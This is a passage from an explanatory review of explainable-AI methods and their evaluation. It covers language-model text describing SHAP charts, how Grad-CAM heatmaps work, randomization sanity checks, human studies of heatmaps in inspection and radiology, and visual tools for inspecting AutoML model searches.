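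The result for trust is even less secure. In ratings of only the first seven charts each person saw, before they had seen the other version, the gain in perceived understanding is still 0.35, while the gain in trust falls to 0.10 and is no longer significant. This smaller comparison is much less precise, so it doesn't rule out a real effect. But the main evidence comes from people who saw both versions, and some may have rated the second set with the first in mind.

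Even if the increase in trust is real, it is an improvement only if the models deserve it. As in the experiment with video recommendations, the researchers didn't compare reactions to correct and incorrect predictions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the extra trust was warranted. If all seven models had been as unfair as the loan model, a gain of 0.26 in trust would have been a reason to withdraw the text.

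The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol also encouraged a favourable tone. It had to present the chart as a tool for supporting decisions, end with how the chart helps users, and include relevant improvements in accuracy. In the circuit-board text, it accordingly wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Two texts contained favourable information about performance and a third contained unfavourable information. Without these three charts, the gain in trust was still 0.22, so the performance information can't account for most of the gain. But the remaining texts had the same structure and tone. A comparison with equally long, equally confident text that explained nothing would have shown how much of the effect came from the content.

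XAIstories, a system by David Martens and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short narratives. Unlike the texts in the experiment, its stories are based on the explanation's numbers, not on a picture of a chart. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, the system's evaluation measured, among other things, how convincing people found the stories, how likely they were to use them, how quickly they worked and how confident they felt. But a convincing story can also mislead, because it gives reasons that SHAP values don't provide. In the house-price example, A contributed 6 and B contributed 4. A story might add that families will pay extra for a big house near good schools. This could be true of the housing market, but the two numbers don't support it, and a reader couldn't tell that the language model had added it.

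Generated text can improve performance in some settings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* cites a radiology study in which explanations from language models made diagnoses more accurate. It also cites TalkToModel, a system that lets people ask questions about a model in ordinary language, as evidence that conversation can improve objective task performance. A system like TalkToModel can query the model to answer a question. A homeowner can't learn what effect another room would have from a text that only describes a SHAP chart, because the chart doesn't contain that information.

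Xuan and colleagues suggest stating the limits of an explanation and adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. For a SHAP chart, this could be a sentence saying that the bars don't predict the effect of changing a feature, next to a curve that does. The circuit-board text similarly warned that the heatmap showed where the model had detected a fault but not why. A researcher could test the idea by repeating the question about an increase in a feature, with and without the sentence about the bars, and counting how many people still say that the price will rise or fall.

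## Heatmaps that mark the pixels behind an image classification

A bar chart can show the 12 features of a house-price model, but a 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and none has a name to use as a label. Explanations of image classifiers are therefore usually heatmaps. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods for making them, estimates how much each part of an image raised the network's score for a particular class.

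### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. ("Feature" here means a pattern the network has learned, not an input variable.) Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, so their patterns can be as complex as an ear or a wheel. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, whose maps respond to parts of objects but still record where those parts are.

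To explain the class "cat", the software takes these steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps and the score for "cat".
2. For every activation in every map, it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the cat score would rise if that activation rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients within each map to get one weight for the map.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
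5. It changes negative totals to zero.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

In symbols, let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$, let $Z$ be the number of cells in a map, and let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$. The weights $\alpha_k^c$ and the heatmap $L^c$ are then

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

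Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps with four cells each. If the gradients in the first map are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, its weight is their average, 0.5. If those in the second are −0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}-0.2\begin{bmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.6\\-0.2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and changing the negative values to zero gives

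$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom right of the image therefore counted most towards "cat", and the top left counted half as much.

The top right had a total of −0.6, so it counted against "cat" more than the top left counted for it. In the finished heatmap, it looks the same as a region that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they probably belong to other objects, and found that heatmaps without this step sometimes marked more than the intended class. To see the evidence against "cat", a user can reverse the signs of the gradients. In the example, this would give 0.6 at the top right, 0.2 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere.

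Enlarging the map to fit the image also affects what viewers see. The networks in the original paper had final maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. The software fills the space between cells by blending their values. In the small example, the centre of the image would get 0.375, the average of the four cells, although the method calculated nothing for that point. This blending produces the smooth edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap, so the edges don't show the outline of what mattered.

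Software also usually rescales the colours so that the highest value in each heatmap is red. If every number in the example were a hundred times smaller, the heatmap would look the same. A bright red patch therefore shows which part of the image counted most, but not how much it counted.

### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves out

Heatmaps show at a glance where an image region lies and roughly how far it extends. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the one for "boxer" covers the dog. A sentence could convey the same information, because these regions have short names. Heatmaps are more useful for regions that are hard to describe in words, such as an irregular shadow that crosses two ribs on an X-ray, or the part of a circuit board between two unlabelled components.

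As with the boat's mast, the viewer can't tell from a heatmap which property of the region mattered. The cat could be marked in red because of its shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they combine it with Guided Backpropagation. This older method estimates the influence of individual pixels by working backwards through the network, setting negative values to zero at many points. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, brings out the cat's stripes and pointed ears, but the viewer still has to assume that the network responded to the striped pattern itself.

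A network might fail on dark or blurred photographs, but a heatmap can't show that darkness or blur is the cause, because these properties belong to the whole image and there is no patch to colour. Heatmaps also explain little when a network misses an object. If it doesn't detect the horse in a photograph, the heatmap for "horse" is usually almost empty, which shows only that the network found little evidence of one.

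Selvaraju and colleagues' best example of a discovery made with heatmaps shows how much the viewer has to work out. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right on a separate test. The heatmaps highlighted the face and hair. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to tell men from women, so they counted the men and women in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

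A highlighted patch on someone's face could equally have meant that the network was looking for glasses or surgical masks. The researchers thought of the explanation because they knew about gender stereotypes, and the count and the retraining supported it. They also had to notice the same thing in several heatmaps. Software can help with this by sorting large numbers of heatmaps into groups.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

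A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. An edge detector will neatly outline a bird's head and wings, and a viewer who expects a bird classifier to use those parts may mistake the outline for an explanation.

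The researchers proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could memorise the training images but only guess on new ones. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both cases.

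Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed a test of whether heatmaps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed even with all the weights random. This matters for finding faults in a network, since heatmaps from these two methods would look much the same whether or not the network had learned the right thing.

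Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and the other, Integrated Gradients, does something similar. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero, so the product is zero whatever the gradient, and the heatmap has the shape of the digit even if the gradients are random. Its positive and negative values do change, however. When Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account, the correlation between the original heatmaps and the new ones fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. When they ignored the signs, much of the similarity remained, and they could still make out a bird in the heatmap.

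Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the similarity measure. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), its heatmaps from the large photograph classifier stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the images used. If an image contains only a digit, a heatmap for a trained network should mark the digit. A random network may also respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else, so similar heatmaps for the two networks could both be correct.

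Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks in which the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one task, each image consisted of two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. Its heatmap for the trained network marked the espresso, while its heatmap for the random network marked both halves. This result shows that the method can depend on what a network has learned, though Yona and Greenfeld rely mainly on example heatmaps, and the result doesn't make the method more informative about ordinary photographs with one object in the middle.

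Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test rewards noise. SSIM compares two heatmaps patch by patch, and one of the factors it multiplies together is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch of heatmaps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.01. If the two heatmaps still share some structure, with a covariance of 0.5, the factor is about 0.50. If both are pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is about 0.005. Noise therefore gets an almost perfect result, though it explains nothing. Plain gradients tend to be noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

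Binder and colleagues also argue that a good heatmap should keep some of its structure when the software randomizes only the upper layers, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay unmarked. In their example images, the lake and the grass stayed unmarked, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stood out both before and after randomization.

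A different test gave nearly the opposite ranking. Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image and checked whether the network's score changed most for the parts with the highest attributions. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network. They concluded that randomization is unsuitable for ranking methods, though they didn't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model.

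Researchers still use the test, though some give it less weight. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it along with later variants, such as one that averages over noisy copies of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and uses the test only as a complementary check. Other papers, including *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), use it as one of their main tests of whether heatmaps reflect what a model has learned.

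The choice of similarity measure remains a problem because it can change the result of the test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a test of a medical image classifier that produces its own heatmaps. After randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new heatmaps was 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, so the method seems to have failed badly. But the tenth of the image marked most important in the old heatmap and the tenth marked most important in the new one overlapped by only 0.109, about what one would expect by chance, so the method passed by that measure.

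Both can be true. For example, heatmaps with the values (5, 4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 4, 5) have a cosine similarity of 72/73, or about 0.986, although the most important part of the image has moved from the first cell to the last. Smooth heatmaps without negative values will nearly always look similar on this measure, so the overlap is more useful to a viewer who wants to know which part counted most.

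It is reasonable to treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient if the experimenter chooses the images and the measure well. A failure on single-object photographs is a reason to investigate further, and a pass rules out only the crudest fault, a heatmap unrelated to the trained network.

### What people learn from heatmaps

None of these tests measures whether people learn anything from looking at a heatmap. Rong and colleagues note that only about 20% of projects evaluating explanations use human subjects.

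Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers visual explanations of photographs containing two kinds of object, and asked which kind each explanation was for. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. In a second experiment, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks that had both classified the image correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the network that was more accurate overall as more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

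The second result is surprising for two methods that later failed the randomization tests, because workers recognised the better network from heatmaps that barely depend on its weights. One possibility is that the networks had different architectures, which can affect a heatmap even before training. Workers may have preferred the cleaner picture, which may have come from the better network only by coincidence.

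Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a harder task. Their 64 participants, all with a technical background, had to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, they first saw 12 similar examples with the network's outputs, some right and some wrong. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of the examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the new photograph.

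Participants with heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, the difference is less than one correct prediction. Heatmaps made no difference to participants' confidence.

Even the better score is low. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants could have got a hint of this from the examples, where the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12. They seem to have expected the network to be right, since they predicted a correct answer 67% of the time, but it was right only 43% of the time. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of its correct answers, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design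 the experiment to compare these types of case.

The heatmaps did change what people paid attention to. The researchers asked participants what they thought the network was sensitive to, and sorted the answers into things a heatmap could mark, such as ears and legs, and general properties, such as colour, background and image quality. Things a heatmap could mark made up 84% of the answers from people who saw heatmaps, compared with 55% from those who didn't. This focus helps if the network relies on ears and legs, but it may have drawn people away from the right answer if the network fails because a photograph is too dark.

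People also need to recognise when a prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. The explanations led participants to trust even incorrect predictions, and weren't distinct enough for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE*'s design, partly because it asked for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas such as similarity. Most of the criticism is about two other methods, which compare parts of an image with stored examples, so it does little to weaken the result for Grad-CAM.

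### When heatmaps help

In 2022 Julien Colin and colleagues found that the usefulness of heatmaps varied widely between tasks. Heatmaps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, but not those of one that had to distinguish two species of fox. A plausible explanation is that heatmaps show where the important pixels are but not what makes them important. If the first classifier relies on snow, the heatmap marks the background, which should be irrelevant, so anyone can see that something is wrong. For the foxes, the heatmap presumably marks the animal whichever species it is, and the viewer still needs to know which features of the fox matter.

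The strongest evidence for heatmaps comes from inspection work. Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers an AI system that judged whether electronic products were faulty. Workers who also saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who saw only the system's judgement (96.3% against 88.6%). Radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays also did better with heatmaps.

Three things set these inspectors apart from the people predicting cats and horses. First, they saw a heatmap of the image they were judging, whereas the others had to infer a general rule from examples and apply it to a new photograph. Second, a fault on a circuit board is in one place, so a heatmap can mark it, while the reason a network misses a horse may have no location. Third, the inspectors knew what a fault looks like, so they could overrule the system if the heatmap marked a patch where they could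 see nothing wrong.

The inspectors' job was also easier in one sense, because they had to judge whether the product was faulty, not understand the network. A heatmap can help with that just by showing them where to look, and a circle drawn by a colleague might help as much. The improvement is valuable, and it is evidence that heatmaps direct attention well, but it is only weak evidence that they explain how a model works.

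People who do want to understand the model may need to ask questions. In *Conversational Explanations*, a study of image-classifier explanations made with Grad-CAM and three other methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group could question a language model trained for the purpose, one could question a general-purpose model, and one read written material about the explanations. The first group's comprehension improved most. True answers can supply information the picture lacks, such as what the colours measure. However, the researchers had to filter false statements out of the training conversations, using a detector that was right only about 80% of the time.

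### Heatmaps, boxes, reports and a chatbot in radiology

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 people to rate ways of explaining an AI system's diagnosis of a chest X-ray. They describe the participants as physicians, but about five were medical students, and only about four specialised in radiology. Most had no experience of AI-based diagnosis.

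The participants compared an X-ray with a diagnosis but no explanation, a heatmap, a box drawn around the diseased area, a written report, a conversation with a chatbot, and combinations of these. They rated each from 1 to 5 on whether it was understandable and complete, whether it would speed up diagnosis, and whether they could use it in practice:

| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speed | Usable in practice |
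|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

The heatmap scored lower than no explanation on everything except completeness. The box did much better, so the participants were not simply rejecting visual explanations. A box shows place and rough extent without the reader having to interpret shades of colour, and it looks like the marks people draw on X-rays. The box and report together scored highest in every column, as one might expect if the box locates the problem and the report describes it. Participants rated the heatmap and report together 2.88 for use in practice, a full point below the box and report.

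These ratings are opinions, not measurements of diagnostic accuracy. The speed column, for example, shows whether people thought an explanation would save time, but nobody timed them. The explanations also differed in content, since a report can mention the heart and the other lung, which a heatmap for one disease leaves out. Most doctors also already know how to read a report.

Wagner and Schlippe also ran a small test of decisions, with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each type of explanation. Overall, half the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the box and report, 32% of diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. With only one incorrect case per type, a single difficult X-ray could have changed how the types ranked. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment judged many more images and did better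 with heatmaps, so the low ratings are better evidence that doctors dislike heatmaps than that heatmaps make their diagnoses worse.

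## Charts of an automated search for a model

The second kind of chart shows how a model was chosen, whereas risk curves, SHAP charts and heatmaps describe the chosen model. This kind matters most in automated machine learning (AutoML), where a program does most of the choosing.

An analyst gives the program a dataset, a measure of success and a limit on the search, such as one hour. The program builds a pipeline, fits it, scores it on cases it held back, and uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. When it reaches the limit, it returns a list of pipelines ranked by score, often called a leaderboard.

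Even a modest set of possible models is too large to try in full. Ten algorithms with four hyperparameters each, and ten possible values for each hyperparameter, give $10 \times 10^4 = 100{,}000$ combinations, before counting different ways to prepare the data. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019), in *ATMSeer*, say a typical search tries 100 to 400 models, which would be at most 0.4% of those combinations.

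### What the ranked list leaves out

A ranking can make tiny differences between models look important. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an expert wanted a model to distinguish bladder-cancer patients from healthy people, using 559 records. The program tried 250 models. The top ten came from four different algorithms, and their scores ranged only from 0.936 to 0.939, so there was little reason to prefer the one ranked first. The expert chose k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a patient by the most similar patients in the data, because most versions of it had scored well. He couldn't have learned this from the top ten, which leave out the versions that scored badly.

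A complete log of the search would include the bad versions, but it still has no rows for pipelines the program skipped. To find out whether it ever tried a decision tree more than ten questions deep, a reader has to notice that something is missing. On a chart with an axis for depth, the missing values appear as a gap. (If the axis stops at the deepest tree tried, the chart hides the omission too.)

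Wang and colleagues think that people who can't see what a search has covered tend to distrust the result and raise the search budget as far as they can. Some AutoML systems offer a model's weights as its explanation, a practice that *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* criticises. But even perfect weights would explain only the selected model, not the others the search considered.

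### Three pipelines as three lines

Suppose a program has tried these three pipelines:

| Pipeline | Data preparation | Algorithm | Tree depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rescaled | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 |
| B | Unchanged | Decision tree | 12 | 0.76 |
| C | Rescaled | Nearest neighbours | – | 0.80 |

A parallel-coordinates chart draws each column as a vertical axis and each pipeline as a line that crosses every axis at the pipeline's value. In this example, "rescaled" and "decision tree" are at the top of their axes, and larger numbers are higher up. Line A starts at "rescaled", stays at the top for "decision tree", drops to a depth of 4 and rises to an accuracy of 0.84. Line B starts at the bottom of the first axis, rises to "decision tree", stays high at a depth of 12 and falls to an accuracy of 0.76.

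Lines A and B cross between the last two axes because the deeper tree was less accurate. If dozens of lines crossed there, a reader could see that greater depth generally went with lower accuracy. Roughly parallel lines would mean that greater depth generally went with higher accuracy. The reader can compare only neighbouring axes this way, so to see whether rescaling helped, they would have to move the first axis next to the last.

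Parallel coordinates are one of several lossless displays, since a reader who can follow each line can recover every value from the axes. But a reader can't always follow a line past the point where it meets another. Lines A and B, for example, meet at "decision tree", and if they are the same colour, the reader can't tell whether the rescaled pipeline continues to a depth of 4 or 12.

Line C causes a different problem, because nearest neighbours has no tree depth. With a dozen algorithms, an ordinary chart would need axes for every algorithm's hyperparameters, and each line would have values on only a few. *Conditional Parallel Coordinates* (2019) proposes a chart for data in which some details exist only if a condition holds. It first shows only the axes that all pipelines share. When the user clicks "decision tree", the axes for depth and other tree settings open, and only lines A and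 B run through them.

### Ten data scientists try AutoAIViz

In *AutoAIViz*, Weidele, Weisz and colleagues (2019) added this chart to an AutoML system and tested it. The chart's shared axes show two data-preparation steps, the algorithm, prediction time, a measure of bias between groups, and the AUC on training data and on held-out data. Line colour also shows the algorithm, and new lines appear while the search is running. An ordinary leaderboard appears below the chart.

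The researchers recruited ten professional data scientists on three continents and gave them almost no instruction. After a few minutes of exploration, the participants answered 17 questions about a search that had produced 24 pipelines. They could use the chart, the leaderboard or both:

| Display used | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 108 | 94 (87%) |
| Leaderboard only | 33 | 30 (91%) |
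| Both | 29 | 25 (86%) |

The counts include one opinion question, for which every answer counted as correct. Participants used the chart far more often than the leaderboard, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two. The questions may explain some of the preference, because the researchers had made sure that participants could answer all of them from the chart alone.

The ten participants used the chart and the leaderboard for different tasks. To count how many options the program had tried at each step, all ten used only the chart, and all answered correctly. To choose the pipeline they thought was best, six used only the leaderboard and four used both displays. Four of the ten chose the pipeline at the top of the leaderboard, while five preferred one that was slightly less accurate but had about half the group bias and made predictions twice as fast. This fits Vessey's idea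 that the best display depends on the task.

The axes that open on a click were harder to use. Four of the ten participants answered incorrectly when asked how many hyperparameters one algorithm had. Some counted values instead of axes. Several also found the chart crowded with only 24 lines, so it may work poorly with more.

Participants rated their understanding of AutoML at 2.4 out of 5 before the session and 3.6 afterwards, a significant increase. Trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3, which was not significant. Weidele and colleagues suspect that a larger sample would have confirmed the rise in trust, and they credit the system with the rise in understanding. However, the experiment had no comparison group, and ten data scientists who spent the same quarter of an hour with the leaderboard might also have felt that they understood AutoML better. Participants were also rating only how well they thought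 they understood it. They answered the factual questions just once, so those answers can't show improvement.

### Redirecting a search while it runs

AutoAIViz lets users watch a search. ATMSeer also lets them pause it, change what the program may try, and start it again. ATMSeer's display has three levels. The first has a histogram of scores for each algorithm. Clicking an algorithm opens the second, which shows its main versions, such as support vector machines with different mathematical forms. The third plots each numerical hyperparameter against the score.

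Wang and colleagues showed three prospective users three designs for the third level: parallel coordinates, a projection and a set of scatterplots. All three users rejected the projection because it hid the hyperparameter values. They liked parallel coordinates but had to click and drag a lot to use them. They all preferred the scatterplots, because they mostly wanted to compare one hyperparameter at a time with the score. Three people are too few to settle which design is best, but their reason is good, since a scatterplot shows that comparison without the user having to rearrange axes.

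An expert improved one search by redirecting it. The data were artificial, with 1,000 cases and 10 features. After 150 models, the best score was 0.887, and the display showed that the program had covered 100% of the algorithms. But the program had tried extra trees, an algorithm that combines many decision trees as a random forest does, only three times. Those three models scored close to the best, so the expert restricted the search to extra trees. Another 30 models raised the best score to 0.906.

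He then looked at the scatterplot for the share of features that a tree considers at each split. The usual rule of thumb for 10 features is $\sqrt{10}/10$, or about 0.3, but the models that scored well used shares between 0.7 and 1. He restricted the search to that range, and within another 50 models the score reached 0.922. For comparison, the researchers ran the program 20 times without human help, for 250 models each. Six runs scored above 0.91, but none reached 0.92.

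This is better evidence than a satisfied user's opinion, because it includes a measured result and a baseline. But it is one person's success on one dataset, compared with 20 unattended runs, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the charts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the expert may have done better because he narrowed the search more aggressively than the program did. He might have made the same decisions with a table of the best score and number of attempts for each algorithm.

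The display also helped two experts find out why the program rarely tried extra trees. Its search method treats each version of an algorithm as a separate option when choosing what to try next. If every version first gets five attempts, an algorithm with 12 versions gets 60 attempts, while one with two versions gets only 10, however promising it looks. Extra trees had few versions, so it got few attempts. One of the experts had helped write the AutoML system, which presumably made the cause easier to recognise.

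In a separate study, 13 graduate students used ATMSeer to look for a model and then answered eight factual questions about a finished search. They got 99 of the 104 answers right. All 13 could identify the algorithm the program had tried most often. Eleven were confident in the model they had selected, but the study didn't test whether their choices were better than those they would have made from a ranked list. Only seven opened the third level, which had helped the expert raise his score from 0.906 to 0.922.

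### Comparing finished pipelines

AutoAIViz shows pipelines with exactly three steps in a row, and ATMSeer shows only the last step, the algorithm. Ono, Castelo and colleagues (2020) designed *PipelineProfiler* to compare pipelines of any shape from different AutoML systems, including those that branch and rejoin. They worked with a US defence research programme whose 20 systems had produced 10,131 pipelines for 40 datasets. The systems' developers had been reading these pipelines as text files, one at a time.

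PipelineProfiler's main display is close to a table. Each row is a pipeline, each column is a possible step, and a mark shows that the pipeline uses the step. Bars beside the rows show the scores. Bars above the columns show how strongly the use of each step correlates with the score:

$$r=\frac{\bar m_1-\bar m_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_0}{n^2}}$$

Here $\bar m_1$ and $\bar m_0$ are the average scores with and without the step, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of pipelines with and without the step, out of $n$. If two pipelines with a feature-selection step score 0.9 and 0.8, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.5, the averages are 0.85 and 0.55, $s$ is about 0.158, and $r$ is about 0.95.

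A high correlation doesn't prove that the step helped. The search program chooses which steps to combine, so a useless step can look valuable if the program mostly pairs it with a good algorithm. The software can also look for pairs and triples of steps that do better together. One collection in the evaluation had 71 different steps, which make 59,640 pairs and triples, but only 103 pipelines, so some of these combinations may well correlate with the score by chance.

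A second display merges several pipelines into one diagram and colours each step by the pipelines that contain it. To decide whether to merge two steps, the software compares the penalty for replacing one with the other to the penalty for deleting one and adding the other, which is initially 0.8. Replacement has an initial penalty of 0.5 if the steps are of the same type, such as two classifiers, so the software merges them. If the types differ, the penalty is 1, so it keeps them separate. The software also adjusts these penalties for how the steps are connected.

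A developer could infer from merged diagrams how other systems search. One system's five best pipelines were identical except for the final algorithm, which suggests that the system fills in a fixed template. Another system had four pipelines with the same structure but different hyperparameters, and their mean squared errors ranged from 20.68 to 29.48. This system apparently chooses the structure first and then tunes the hyperparameters. A leaderboard sorted by error would have scattered these four pipelines across places 1, 9, 15 and 17 of that system's results.

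The display also helped a developer improve his own system, AlphaD3M, whose best pipeline for one dataset had ranked 18th, with an accuracy of 0.79. When he sorted the matrix by score, he saw that the best pipelines often included a step for selecting features and the worst did not. He also found that AlphaD3M's slow pipelines, which took about 10 seconds instead of less than one, all included a step that converts categories into yes-or-no columns, which was unnecessary because the dataset contained only numbers. After he changed how AlphaD3M handled both steps and gave priority to a promising combination, its accuracy rose to 0.88, the best of any system. This gain was measured on the dataset he had been studying, so it doesn't show whether the changes helped on others.

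In a broader evaluation, six data scientists each explored a dataset for half an hour while thinking aloud. They found unnecessary steps, and one learned that the best pipelines for his dataset were also the fastest, contrary to his expectations. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave the tool an average of 82.9 out of 100. But the same six people's wishes had guided the tool's design, so they were likely to find it at least somewhat useful.

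### Few experts and no plain table

None of the three evaluations compared its charts with a plain table of the same information. The study of AutoAIViz came closest, but its participants chose which display to consult for each question, so the people and questions differed between the two displays. Ono and colleagues made no comparison, although the text files their participants had been using were an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues considered comparing their system with a baseline but decided that this would be "unfair", because the baseline gave users too little detail to make informed decisions. They could have used a better baseline, such as a sortable table of every attempt with the same controls for redirecting the search.

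These weaknesses are common. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visual tools for people who build machine-learning models. All 52 relied on case studies, and only eight measured how well users performed. In 27 papers somebody acted on what they had learned from the tool, but that person was an expert user rather than one of the tool's designers in only 15. Only 19 reported how the action affected the model. Many papers used familiar datasets, and several consulted the same few experts both to design a tool and to judge it.

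Subramonyam and Hullman mainly object that a successful case proves only that a tool can help. To show that it usually does, researchers would have to study more cases and compare them with what experts achieve without it. Readers also need to know how many cases the designers looked through before finding a good one. Subramonyam and Hullman accept exploratory work with a few experts but object to general claims based on it. They recommend that papers report how long people took to learn a tool, where they got confused, and how the model performed before and after they used the tool.

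The three AutoML tools are not among the 52, but much of the criticism applies to them. ATMSeer and PipelineProfiler do better than most in one respect, because both papers give scores before and after a change. There is little evidence of wider use. Ono and colleagues say that members of the research programme were already using PipelineProfiler in their work, but that is the group it was built for.

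A later survey, *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026), is much more favourable. It classified 184 papers from a leading visualization conference. In 60.3% of them, users took concrete action through the tool, such as correcting labels or changing a hyperparameter. In another 12.5%, they acted outside it, for example by writing code. A further 12% only suggested possible actions, and 15.2% reported none. Xing and colleagues conclude that their work gives "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of such tools.

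That conclusion is too strong. The survey counts actions whether or not they improved the model, and an analyst using a table can change a hyperparameter too. The survey also doesn't cite Subramonyam and Hullman or supply the comparisons they ask for. It is more persuasive when it argues from theory that charts are a compromise between summary statistics, which discard too much, and raw data, which take too long to read. Anscombe's quartet illustrates the same point. But a sortable table with a few well-chosen summaries is also a compromise, and the survey doesn't test which works better for steering a search.

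Xing and colleagues also note that automating a search creates new settings to choose. Since 2022, a growing number of tools have accepted instructions in ordinary language as well as through buttons and sliders. Ordinary-language instructions are hard to chart because parallel coordinates need an axis for each choice and PipelineProfiler's matrix needs a column for each possible step. The same difficulty arises if a language model writes every pipeline as new code. Somebody must first decide which differences between the programs to record, and the chart will omit the rest.

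## How grouped heatmaps exposed a flawed horse classifier

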